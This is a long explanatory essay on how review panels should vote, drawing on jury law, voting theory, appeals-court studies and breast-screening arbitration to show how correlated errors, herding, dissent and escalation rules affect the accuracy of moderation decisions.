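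In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court ended convictions for serious crimes by a vote of ten jurors out of twelve. Louisiana had sentenced Evangelisto Ramos to life in prison for murder even though two of his twelve jurors voted to acquit. The Court's majority relied on what "trial by an impartial jury" meant when the Sixth Amendment was adopted and refused to weigh the costs and benefits of unanimity, so the ruling is not evidence that unanimous juries are more accurate.

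Its account of the rule's history is more useful. Louisiana dropped its unanimity requirement for jury verdicts at an 1898 convention whose delegates wanted to preserve white supremacy. Black citizens had a right to sit on juries, but allowing verdicts despite a few dissenting votes let the white majority ignore theirs. A two-of-three rule gives any two validators the same power over the third. If a post is in Urdu and only one validator reads Urdu, the other two can outvote the person who understands it best.

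Juries in 49 US states must now be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, while Oregon accepts acquittals that are not unanimous (Povilonis, 2026). A single American juror can therefore usually block either verdict. This differs from a three-of-three panel in which one vote to dismiss ends the case in the user's favour.

Scotland's criminal juries are closer to such a panel. They have 15 members, and if too few vote to convict, the accused goes free, as *Trial by jury in Scotland* explains. Until recently, eight votes were enough to convict. For trials that began on or after 1 January 2026, a conviction needs at least two-thirds of the jurors, or ten votes, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. The same reform abolished "not proven", a second acquittal verdict alongside "not guilty".

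The government had first proposed juries of 12 with a two-thirds majority, which would have kept the threshold at eight votes. Parliament kept the 15 jurors and passed the reform in September 2025 by 71 votes to 46. The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) objected that the changes were untested. The table suggests that they will matter most in close cases. Moving from eight votes to ten makes little difference when 80% of the pool would convict, but at 60% it cuts the chance of reaching the threshold from 79% to 40%.

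### Unanimity and strategic voting

The calculations so far assume that validators vote for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimity rule gives people a reason to vote against what they believe. If they do, a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

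Suppose a panel of three needs all three votes to uphold a flag, and one validator thinks the post is harmless. If either colleague votes to dismiss, the panel will dismiss the flag whatever she does. Her vote matters only when both colleagues vote to uphold, which means two competent people saw a violation where she saw none. In the running example, two votes to uphold and one to dismiss mean a 79% chance that the flag is well-founded. If she minds both kinds of error equally, she should vote to uphold the flag against her own judgement.

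Her colleagues can reason in the same way, and she can then infer less from their votes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. At this equilibrium in the running example, each validator would vote to uphold 11% of the time when she believes a post is harmless. The panel would make five or six wrongful upholds instead of one. That is well below the 20 under honest two-of-three voting, so unanimity still protects people from wrongful upholds when the panel has only three members.

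Under a unanimity rule, larger panels do much worse. With twelve validators, each one would vote to uphold the flag on 71% of the posts she thinks harmless. The panel would wrongly uphold about 18 flags and wrongly dismiss about 90. Requiring seven votes out of twelve would produce less than one error of either kind. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that as a jury grows, its probability of error approaches zero under any fixed voting threshold short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

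The cost table also shows that requiring three of three votes leads to strategic voting only if the validators care less about wrongful upholds than the person who chose the rule. A validator who considers a wrongful uphold ten times as bad as a wrongful dismissal won't think a 79% chance is enough to uphold, so she has no reason to vote against her own reading. An organisation that wants unanimity before a permanent ban should therefore tell validators why it considers a wrongful ban so serious.

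According to Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen cautioned that the model is abstract. Among other things, the model leaves out what happens when a jury cannot agree and what jurors tell each other before voting. Feddersen didn't present the result as a case for changing the law.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added each of those features to the model in turn, starting with the mistrial. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a lone vote to acquit leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, and a lone vote to convict also leads to one. A juror's vote can now change the outcome both when everyone else votes to convict and when everyone else votes to acquit. She can therefore no longer assume that the others have all seen signs of guilt, and she does best to vote as she sees the evidence.

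The second version added communication. If jurors take a straw poll and answer honestly, each learns what the others believe and no longer has to infer it from the voting rule. In both versions, under fairly general conditions, honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

How far this defence applies to a panel depends on the panel's design. A split vote that leads to a fresh review works somewhat like a mistrial, but the mistrial argument doesn't apply if one vote to dismiss ends the case. A panel that uses sealed votes without discussion to resist pressure also rules out the straw poll, which brings it close to the conditions that Feddersen and Pesendorfer assumed. Even when there is a straw poll, people won't always answer it honestly. A juror who worries more than the others about convicting the innocent may hide evidence of guilt from them,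 and Feddersen told Chen that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than people had thought.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They replaced guilt and innocence with two jars. The red jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the blue jar held the reverse. Each member of a group privately saw one ball from a jar chosen at random, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Under the unanimity rule, the group chose red, the equivalent of a conviction, only if everybody voted red.

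| Unanimity rule, no discussion | Groups of three | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share voting red after seeing a blue ball | 31% | 65% |
| Observed share | 36% | 48% |

Many people did vote against their own evidence, and they did it more often in the larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the increase was smaller than predicted, which lowers the error rate under unanimity. With fully strategic voting, groups of six would wrongly choose red 19% of the time under unanimity, compared with 7% under majority rule. If 48% of those who see a blue ball vote red, the 19% falls to about 7%, even if everyone who sees a red ball votes red. In the experiment, groups of six made this mistake less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction.

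People may find it hard to work out what a decisive vote implies. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) compared groups that voted all at once with groups whose members voted in turn. Later voters used what they could infer from the earlier votes, but people who voted at the same time did not reliably consider what it would mean if their own vote were decisive.

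Davenport and Winet (2022) argue in *Pivotal voting* that the chance to tip the result can itself change how someone votes, apart from any pressure to join the majority. Their example is a juror who has yet to vote when nine others want to convict, two want to acquit, and the rule requires ten votes. On a two-of-three panel with open votes, the third validator would be in that position whenever the first two disagreed. Sealed votes keep her from knowing that hers will decide the case, unless she knows that she is called in only after a split. An organisation that uses a third validator this way should hide the split from her, for example by mixing those cases with ones that she is the first to see.

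## Shared mistakes, discussion and dissent

Sealed votes stop validators from copying one another, but three people voting alone can still make the same mistake. The two-of-three figures so far assume that validators make the same mistake only by chance.

### Flags that fool the whole pool

Suppose that 5% of unfounded flags fool every validator in the pool. A post may quote a violent line from a song that none of them knows, for example. Each validator still wrongly upholds 10% of unfounded flags overall, so a test of individual accuracy would show nothing unusual. The panel's error rate follows in four steps:

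1. Half of each validator's mistakes come from the flags that fool everyone. The other half, also 5% of all unfounded flags, must come from the remaining 95%.
2. On those remaining flags, her error rate *e* is therefore 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%.
3. If validators err independently there, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about 0.8%.
4. The panel gets every flag in the first group wrong and 0.8% of the rest, which gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576.

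A two-of-three panel therefore wrongly upholds about 5.8% of unfounded flags instead of 2.8%. In the running example, that is 40 of the 700 instead of 20.

| Validators, deciding by majority | Wrongful upholds, independent errors | Wrongful upholds, 5% of flags fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 |
| 7 | 2 | 35 |
| 101 | 0 | 35 |

Adding validators can reduce only the errors in the second group. Every validator upholds the flags that fool everyone, so the rate never falls below 5%. A higher threshold doesn't help either. Requiring three votes out of three would leave 35 wrongful upholds, compared with about one if errors were independent.

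*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups combine their judgements, proves a general version of this. As a group grows, its majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which something affecting all members makes them more likely to be wrong than right. If a blurred photo cuts every validator's accuracy from 90% to 60%, adding validators can still overcome the problem, but if it cuts their accuracy to 40%, adding validators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

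The paper also converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*), where *n* is the panel size and *γ* is the correlation between two members' votes. This measure concerns how much the vote share varies from panel to panel. On unfounded flags, *γ* is about 0.47, so three validators are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about two.

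### Where shared mistakes come from

Shared mistakes have several causes, and each needs its own remedy. If a guideline is unclear, as the Oversight Board suspected in the Taliban case, it will also mislead new validators who follow it carefully, so the organisation has to rewrite it. If the case file leaves out the second half of a video, all the validators judge the same fragment, and they need the complete file. An AI flag on the screen can also push all three validators toward the same answer.

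Shared mistakes that come from training and background are harder to fix. Validators who took the same course may all have learned to read a certain hand gesture as a gang sign. Validators from one country may all miss a joke from another. Drawing members with different training or backgrounds helps if they then misjudge different posts. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that a majority can become more accurate when groups within it tend to err on different cases, even if some voters are poorly informed.

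Experts who work alone seem to make many mistakes that their colleagues don't. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, 36 professional analysts judged 48 pairs of prints, taking 20 seconds over each. The researchers then drew random groups of three or more and counted their votes. Majorities recognised more true matches than individuals did and declared fewer false matches.

Doctors' diagnoses are more accurate when combined, too. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* reports 62.5% accuracy for individuals and 85.6% for groups of nine. However, an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three on the combined list, which is easier than a yes-or-no decision. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* found similar gains for spine images, but when readers differed a lot in skill, the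 group did worse than its best member.

AI models are a less promising source of independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers AI agents that are each right 80% of the time and err together about as often as pairs of real models from different families. Depending on the pair, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error would remain no matter how many agents voted. An organisation that replaced its three validators with three AI models could therefore get decisions little more accurate than one model's.

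### Voting in turn

Suppose the organisation drops sealed voting and lets validators vote one after another, each seeing the earlier votes. The first validator dismisses a flag. The second thinks the flag is right, but she knows that the first is as accurate as she is, so their opinions cancel out. Only 30% of all flags are well-founded, so her best guess is that this one isn't, and she votes to dismiss it. The panel has now dismissed the flag with two votes, even though the second validator, and perhaps the third, thought it was right.

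Economists call it an information cascade when people sensibly follow those who decided before them and their own information never reaches the group. If all three validators reason this way, the panel makes about 46 mistakes per 1,000 flags (13 wrongful upholds and 33 wrongful dismissals), compared with 28 if votes are sealed.

Conformity is a related problem, but it doesn't require such a calculation. A validator may give way because she assumes the others can't both be wrong or doesn't want to be the only one to disagree. A bonus for voting with the majority would give her another reason to give way.

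The best real-world evidence on voting in turn comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs and medical devices. Members used to announce their votes one by one. In 2007 the FDA told them to vote simultaneously, partly because it worried about herding. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn were actual herd votes.

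*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts of 563 of these meetings, held between 1999 and 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, but the paper explains this differently. Members who could no longer wait to hear their colleagues' votes had more reason to find out beforehand what they knew. They asked one another more questions, shared the speaking time more equally and covered more topics. Once the researchers allowed for the breadth of the discussion, the direct effect of the voting method shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

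The drugs recommended after the change were less likely to be withdrawn later or to need a prominent safety warning. The committees hadn't simply become stricter, since they recommended a slightly larger share of drugs. But other changes around 2007 may have contributed to this before-and-after difference. The comparison also counts only drugs that ran into trouble, so it leaves out good drugs that the committees wrongly rejected.

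*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on one device panel and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Herding alone doesn't explain this, because later speakers who followed earlier ones should have joined the majority. The cause is unclear, but the result suggests that speaking order matters, which is a reason to randomise it or to have validators exchange written comments simultaneously.

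### What discussion can fix, and what it can break

The FDA committees voted simultaneously after a day of discussion, so a panel can discuss a case and still vote simultaneously. A stricter design would forbid any contact before the vote. That prevents conformity, but it also stops validators from sharing information the others lack.

Suppose one validator in five knows the song quoted in the post. A random panel of three then has a 49% chance of including at least one who knows it. If the panelists vote without talking, a single validator who knows the song loses two to one, so the panel gets the post right only when it includes at least two, which happens 10% of the time. If one validator who knows the song could send the others a short message saying "these are song lyrics", with a link, the panel's success rate could rise from 10% to 49%.

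Discussion could achieve that at most, and real groups often achieve less. According to the research reviewed in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, people spend much of a discussion on what everyone already knows. Explaining something unfamiliar takes effort, and people worry about looking foolish. A validator who recognises the song may also assume that everyone else recognises it too.

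Discussion can also make a decision worse. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) used one new dataset and three older ones to study how yes-or-no votes change when people see one another's answers. People in the majority seldom change their minds, while some in the minority do, so the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right. If the majority starts out wrong, the group then becomes more wrong and looks more certain.

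Exchanging numbers instead of votes doesn't necessarily prevent this. Becker and colleagues give the example of a committee deciding whether to build some software or buy it for $100,000, when building would actually cost less. Before the discussion, the committee's average estimate for building is $132,500, and 60% of members vote against it. Afterwards the average has improved to $120,000, but 80% vote against building, because two members raised their estimates towards the average and past $100,000. The same could happen with validators who share estimates such as "70% likely to be a violation".

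This helps to explain why experiments on discussion seem to contradict each other. Many of those that favoured discussion asked participants for numerical answers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), for example, found that combining the answers of a few small discussion groups gave better results than averaging a large crowd. Findings are mixed even for numerical questions. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites studies in which social influence led to herding and bias. Becker and colleagues conclude that groups that have to vote are most accurate when their members stay independent.

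On a panel of three, the effect of conformity depends on the voting threshold. If two votes are enough to decide the case, a lone dissenter who gives in does not change the result, and the organisation loses only the information that someone disagreed. If upholding requires all three votes, a lone dissenter who gives in changes the decision. If every lone dissenter did so, the three-of-three rule would become a two-of-three rule in practice, with 20 wrongful upholds in the running example instead of one.

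Discussion can also overturn a two-to-one majority. With independent errors, 270 of the 1,000 flags split the panel, and the majority is right on 243 of them and wrong on 27. Discussion reduces mistakes in these cases only if a lone validator who is right persuades her colleagues more than nine times as often as a lone validator who is wrong. That may well happen when the one who is right can point to a fact that anyone can check, but it seems unlikely when the panel disagrees about how offensive a joke is.

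*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), a study in which pairs of people wrote notes on tweets together, concluded that open political signalling limits what they gain from working together. This is another reason to hide validators' identities from one another when they exchange comments.

### Vote, discuss, vote again

A common compromise is to have people judge a case alone, discuss it and then judge it alone again. The Delphi method, an early version for expert forecasts, had people communicate on slips of paper to reduce the pressure to conform. For a panel it could work like this:

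1. Each validator casts a sealed vote and writes down the detail that decided it.
2. If the panel splits, the software shows everyone the three details without names.
3. Validators can add facts and links for a short, fixed time.
4. Each casts a second sealed vote, and anyone who changes her vote names the fact that changed her mind.
5. The organisation keeps both sets of votes.

The second vote is not independent, and members who change their votes tend to join the majority. Supreme Court justices take a first vote in private and can switch before the Court publishes its opinion. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) cites research on the 1969 to 1985 terms, in which at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases, usually to join the majority. Justice Byron White moved to the majority 22.5% of the time when he started in the minority, but joined the dissenters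 only 3.3% of the time when he started in the majority. Good arguments may explain some of those switches, but a panel should expect its members to move toward the majority too.

*Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* used a similar design. People guessed the prices of unfamiliar paintings, discussed some of them in groups of five and then revised their guesses privately. Diverse opinions promoted herding, so a split panel may be especially likely to shift together.

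People who label posts to train or test AI systems already use parts of this procedure. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample, they disagreed on 31 posts. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third person decided the other ten. Most disagreements across the whole dataset concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. Nobody can say whether the 21 agreed labels were better than the original ones, because there was no independent answer to compare them with.

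The same problem arises in *FactPICO* (2024), a project in which evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical research. They discussed documents on which they had strongly disagreed, then rated again on their own. Agreement rose, even on 15 documents they had not discussed. The rise could mean that they understood the questions better or that they had taught one another the same mistakes.

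Validators can hold some discussions away from live cases. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three online workers discussed items they had disagreed on and had to propose a guideline for future raters before they could leave. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for judging toxic comments. An organisation could hold such sessions on closed cases each month and keep live votes sealed. Validators would learn from one another without pressure to change a vote, though a bad guideline could lead them all to make the same mistake.

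### How colleagues change a judge's vote

Judges on American federal appeals courts sit in panels of three, know one another, discuss their cases and can publish a dissent. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) compared the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees in 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 individual votes, on contested subjects such as sex discrimination and environmental rules. Judges are assigned to panels randomly enough for the comparison to be useful, although Chilton and Levy later found signs of departures from randomness in some circuits.

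In the areas where the two groups voted differently, these were the shares of liberal votes:

| Judge appointed by a | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican president | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic president | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. Across all the areas studied, colleagues affected a judge's vote about as much as the judge's own side did. On abortion and the death penalty, however, judges voted with their side regardless of their colleagues, which suggests that people resist their colleagues when they feel strongly enough. In criminal appeals and two other areas, the party of the appointing president made little difference to how judges voted.

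The effect carried over to case outcomes. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal decision in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for panels of two Democratic appointees and one Republican, 39% for one Democratic appointee and two Republicans, and 34% for three Republican appointees. Part of this 27-point spread comes simply from adding up the votes. If every judge had voted independently at the overall rates, 51% liberal for Democratic appointees and 38% for Republican ones, the four figures would have been roughly 51%, 45%, 38% and 32%, a spread of 19 points.

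Sunstein and colleagues offer several explanations. A lone judge may be persuaded by the other two, or may disagree but decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble. Three like-minded judges may push one another towards a more extreme position. A single judge from the other side can act as a whistleblower, because two colleagues who want to stretch the law know that a dissent would expose them. The votes alone aren't enough to tell whether a judge was persuaded or disagreed silently.

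Epstein, Landes and Posner put more weight on judges keeping their disagreement to themselves. They argue that judges avoid dissenting because it is burdensome and rarely achieves much. In the appeals courts, 2.6% of cases had a dissent, compared with 62% in the Supreme Court. They calculate that having nine judges instead of three only about doubles the dissent rate. Even among 1,025 published appeals court opinions, which tend to concern harder cases, only 7.8% had a dissent.

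Writing a dissent takes time and makes work for the majority. After allowing for other differences between cases, Epstein and colleagues found that a dissent was associated with about 1,380 extra words in the majority opinion. The judges who have to do that work may resent the dissenter. Later opinions in the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in the sample. Dissents were also rarer where judges were busier. A 10% rise in cases per judge was associated with a fall of about 7% in the dissent rate.

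A low dissent rate can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. In one of their examples, judges from opposite sides disagree 40% of the time, but an outnumbered judge dissents in only a quarter of those disagreements. On a court with equal numbers from each side, about 8% of cases would have a dissent.

Validators who vote anonymously and rarely or never work with the same colleagues twice lose little goodwill by dissenting. But if only dissenters have to explain their votes, dissent still takes extra time, and a validator with 144 seconds per case will be tempted to go along with the others. Everyone should write a reason before seeing the other votes, so that disagreeing takes no longer than agreeing.

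### What a split vote tells the organisation

If a panel announces only that it upheld a flag, readers can't tell how confident to be in the decision, because that depends on how the votes split. In the running example, a flag upheld by two votes to one has a 79% chance of being right, compared with 99.7% after a unanimous vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split eight to six.

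Shared mistakes can make a split decision more reliable than a unanimous one. If 5% of unfounded flags fool everyone and validators' mistakes on well-founded flags stay independent, the panel unanimously upholds about 219 well-founded flags and 35 unfounded ones, so a unanimous decision to uphold is right 86% of the time. It upholds 73 well-founded flags and five unfounded ones by two votes to one, so a split decision to uphold is right 93% of the time. The split decision is more reliable because a dissenting vote rules out the flags that fool everyone.

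This reversal happens only if those flags fool every validator. If they fooled each validator 90% of the time, unanimous decisions would be more reliable than split ones, at about 90% against 83%. In both cases, a unanimous vote is much less reliable than the 99.7% figure implies, and an organisation that rechecks only split votes will miss most of its shared mistakes.

The organisation can also use the number of splits to look for shared error. If each validator independently upholds 10% of unfounded flags, 27% of such flags should split the panel, compared with only 14% in the shared-error model. If test cases have shown the validators' error rates, and the panel splits far less often than independent errors at those rates would imply, the organisation has reason to suspect that validators are making the same mistakes.

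Repeated split votes over one rule suggest that the rule is unclear or that people really disagree about it. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a study of hate-speech labelling, suggests training AI systems on how much raters vary as well as on their average verdict. A system trained that way could mark a flagged case as one that reasonable people tend to disagree about, instead of presenting it as a clear violation.

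Dissents matter to higher courts too. According to Epstein and colleagues, the Supreme Court agreed to hear 1.7% of cases in which the appeals panel was unanimous and 9.0% of those with a dissent. Harder cases probably attract both dissents and the Court's attention, so the dissent may not be the cause. The political scientists Beim and Kastellec, who studied death-penalty appeals, argue that dissents are informative to higher courts because they are rare. Validators who can dissent freely will do so more often, and each dissent will then be a weaker sign of how serious the problem is, so the written reason has to supply that information.

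Publishing dissents would help users. A suspended user could see, for example, that one validator thought the panel had misread a joke, and could base an appeal on that. Publication would also discourage two careless members from ignoring the third. But on a panel of three, the presence or absence of a published dissent reveals the vote count, which undoes the protection that sealed votes give against bribery. Public dissents may also make some validators more cautious, since an angry user could recognise a dissenter's style or blame the two who didn't dissent.

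Recording every dissent but publishing few seems better. Auditors and anyone hearing an appeal should see all the votes and reasons. In every case, the person judged can receive an editor's summary of the main arguments on both sides, which does not say whether any validator accepted the losing side. Every few months, the organisation can publish the share of split votes under each rule and a selection of dissents from old cases, with enough details changed that nobody can match them to a particular panel.

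## Split votes, deadlock and escalation

A panel deadlocks when it cannot reach any outcome its rules recognise. A panel of three that decides by majority cannot deadlock if each member must choose between the same two outcomes, because at least two members will agree. It can deadlock only if a vote is missing, the rules require more than a majority, or there is a third option.

### Where deadlock comes from

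The table shows how often each cause would produce a deadlock if, as in the running example, validators are right 90% of the time and err independently.

| Cause | What happens | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two validators | They vote one each | 18% |
| Four validators | They vote two each | 4.9% |
| Either outcome needs all three votes | They split two to one | 27% |
| Missed deadlines | Neither outcome gets two votes in time | 7%, if each of three validators is late 10% of the time |
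| Three options | Each option gets one vote | 18%, if 50%, 30% and 20% of the pool favour them |

Validators who withdraw or abstain leave the panel short of votes, just as those who miss the deadline do. Abstentions can outnumber disagreements. In *OneCodeReviewBench*, Mohebifar and Bit (2026) had two software engineers answer each of 100 questions about computer code. The engineers agreed on 85 questions and disagreed on seven. The second engineer abstained on the other eight, in several cases because the programming language or framework was unfamiliar. Mohebifar and Bit left all 15 questions without an agreed answer open for later review.

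Mohebifar and Bit distinguish a reviewer who doesn't know the language from a question that leaves out a rule needed to answer it. A panel should make the same distinction by asking everyone who abstains why. If a validator can't read the post, the organisation needs another validator, but a replacement won't help if the case file is missing half the video.

Many voting rules avoid deadlock on paper by dismissing every flag that fails to get two votes to uphold, so a missing vote counts as a vote to dismiss. If each validator is late 10% of the time, the panel wrongly dismisses 28 of the 300 well-founded flags instead of 8, and the records don't show that lateness caused the additional 20.

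A three-way split is easy to settle when the options have a natural order. Suppose one validator wants to remove a post, one wants to put a warning label on it and one wants to leave it alone. Two want at least a label, and two want nothing harsher than a label, so the label wins.

Votes are harder to settle when the options have no natural order. Validators may have to decide, for example, whether a flagged account is a bot, a hacked account or a parody. Different majorities can think "bot" likelier than "hacked", "hacked" likelier than "parody", and "parody" likelier than "bot". Whoever decides which pair to vote on first can then choose the winner. An organisation can avoid this by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, but the majority answers to those can contradict each other.

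### When the answers contradict the outcome

Take a rule that forbids a post if it calls for violence and also targets real people. Three validators answer both questions:

| | Does it call for violence? | Does it target real people? | Should the panel uphold the flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validator B | Yes | No | No |
| Validator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

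Suppose two of three validators think a post calls for violence, and two think it targets real people. The rule prohibits posts that do both, so the majority's view on each element implies a violation. Yet two validators can want to dismiss the flag without any error in reasoning, because each thinks a different element is missing. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can happen in any court where several judges decide a claim with more than one element.

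The organisation has to decide in advance whether to count votes on the questions or on the outcome. Whenever two validators answer yes to both questions, both methods uphold the flag. They differ only in cases like the one above, where counting by question upholds the flag but counting by outcome dismisses it. Counting by question is therefore never more lenient for a rule of this form.

If each validator answers each question correctly 90% of the time, panels uphold 283 of the 300 well-founded flags when votes are counted by question and 272 when they are counted by outcome. If each of the 700 unfounded flags meets only one of the two conditions, panels wrongly uphold 19 when counting by question and 16 when counting by outcome. The extra violations caught by counting by question outweigh the extra mistakes unless a wrongful uphold is nearly four times as bad as a wrongful dismissal. Counting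 by outcome would be safer for a permanent ban.

Counting by question also makes the decision easier to explain, because the result follows from the published reasons. But it gives the person who writes the questions some influence, because splitting one condition into two narrower ones can change the result without anyone changing their mind about the post.

### Two votes, and a third if they split

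A panel that calls its third validator only when the first two disagree makes the same decisions as if all three had voted, but in the running example it needs an average of 2.18 votes per case instead of three.

This equality holds only if the extra validator comes from the same pool, sees the same case file and knows nothing about the first two votes. If she sees the votes or the reasons behind them, she is an arbiter, and her judgement may be better or worse than an independent one. She learns nothing from the two votes, because they cancel out. The reasons may help her if one validator noticed something the other missed, but they may also mislead her, or she may side with the colleague she respects more.

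The first two validators split on 180 of the 1,000 flags, so the arbiter can affect only those cases. In ten other cases, both validators agree on the wrong answer, so those cases never reach the arbiter.

| Person who settles the split | Wrong decisions on the 180 splits | All wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind validator, right 90% of the time | 18 | 28 |
| Arbiter, right 95% of the time | 9 | 19 |
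| Arbiter, right 80% of the time | 36 | 46 |
| Arbiter who is always right | 0 | 10 |

Even a perfect arbiter leaves ten mistakes, and shared errors would leave more.

### Arbiters in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence on arbiters. Two people judge each mammogram, an arbiter settles their disagreements, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Recalling a woman for more tests corresponds to upholding a flag.

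Britain's breast screening centres don't all settle disagreements between readers the same way. Of the five services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), three sent only disagreements to arbitration, while two sent every mammogram that either reader wanted to recall. In four of the five, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the two readings were not independent.

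Arbitration spares many women a recall. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed two years of disagreements between readers at a unit in Northern Ireland. Consensus meetings discussed 815 women and recalled 312 (38%), of whom 40 had cancer. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that double reading with a consensus discussion would find 37 more cancers than single reading and raise the share of women referred for tests from 1.24% to 1.36%. In one case, the consensus reading overruled a first reader who had found the mammogram suspicious, and the woman later turned out to have cancer.

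In a Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbiters caught 91.2% of the cancers and cleared 52.5% of the healthy women among the cases that reached them. The whole process of two readers and an arbiter caught only 74.0% of cancers. Since arbiters missed fewer than 9% of the cancers they saw, at least two-thirds of the missed cancers never reached an arbiter. In those cases, both readers agreed that the mammogram looked normal, and a rule that escalates only split votes cannot catch that mistake.

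### When arbiters overrule the AI

Hospitals have begun to test AI as one of the two readers, so many of the disagreements the arbiter settles are now between a person and a machine.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women in 2021 and 2022. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results, from which the last column follows:

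| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

Radiologists discussing flagged cases recalled women three times as often when the flag came from one radiologist as when it came from the AI alone, although the AI's flags led them to find twice as many cancers. They also recalled more women when two radiologists had flagged a case and the AI had not than when the AI and one radiologist had both flagged it, but found far fewer cancers among the women recalled after two radiologists' flags.

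One explanation is distrust of the AI. Another, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The comparison also omits cancers in women whom the radiologists did not recall, and only longer follow-up can reveal those.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from two London centres. After exclusions, they analysed 45,602 women whose health over the next 39 months was known. One version of the process kept both original readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, looking at the images before they saw the earlier decisions. No decision in the study affected a patient.

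| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

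The "before" columns show what would happen if a recall from either reader were enough. Under that rule, the AI would have helped flag about a third of the cancers that were otherwise found months or years later. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. After arbitration, the version with AI did about as well as two human readers and saved an estimated 40% of reading time, but it didn't find cancers notably earlier.

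The arbiters overruled 93 correct AI recalls and 2,307 of the 3,124 wrong ones, so they spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for every cancer they dismissed. The earlier scan example treated a missed tumour as 30 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. With that weighting, the 93 dismissed cancers would be as bad as 2,790 unnecessary recalls, more than the 2,307 the arbiters prevented, so overruling the AI would have done slightly more harm than good.

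That conclusion depends on whether a recall would have found the cancer. For 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known location, the AI marked only the wrong place. An arbiter who checks the marked place and sees healthy tissue has good reason to reject the flag, even though the woman has cancer. Without those 36, the overruled cancers count for 1,710 points and the arbiters come out ahead. In 24 other cases, however, the AI marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still overruled it.

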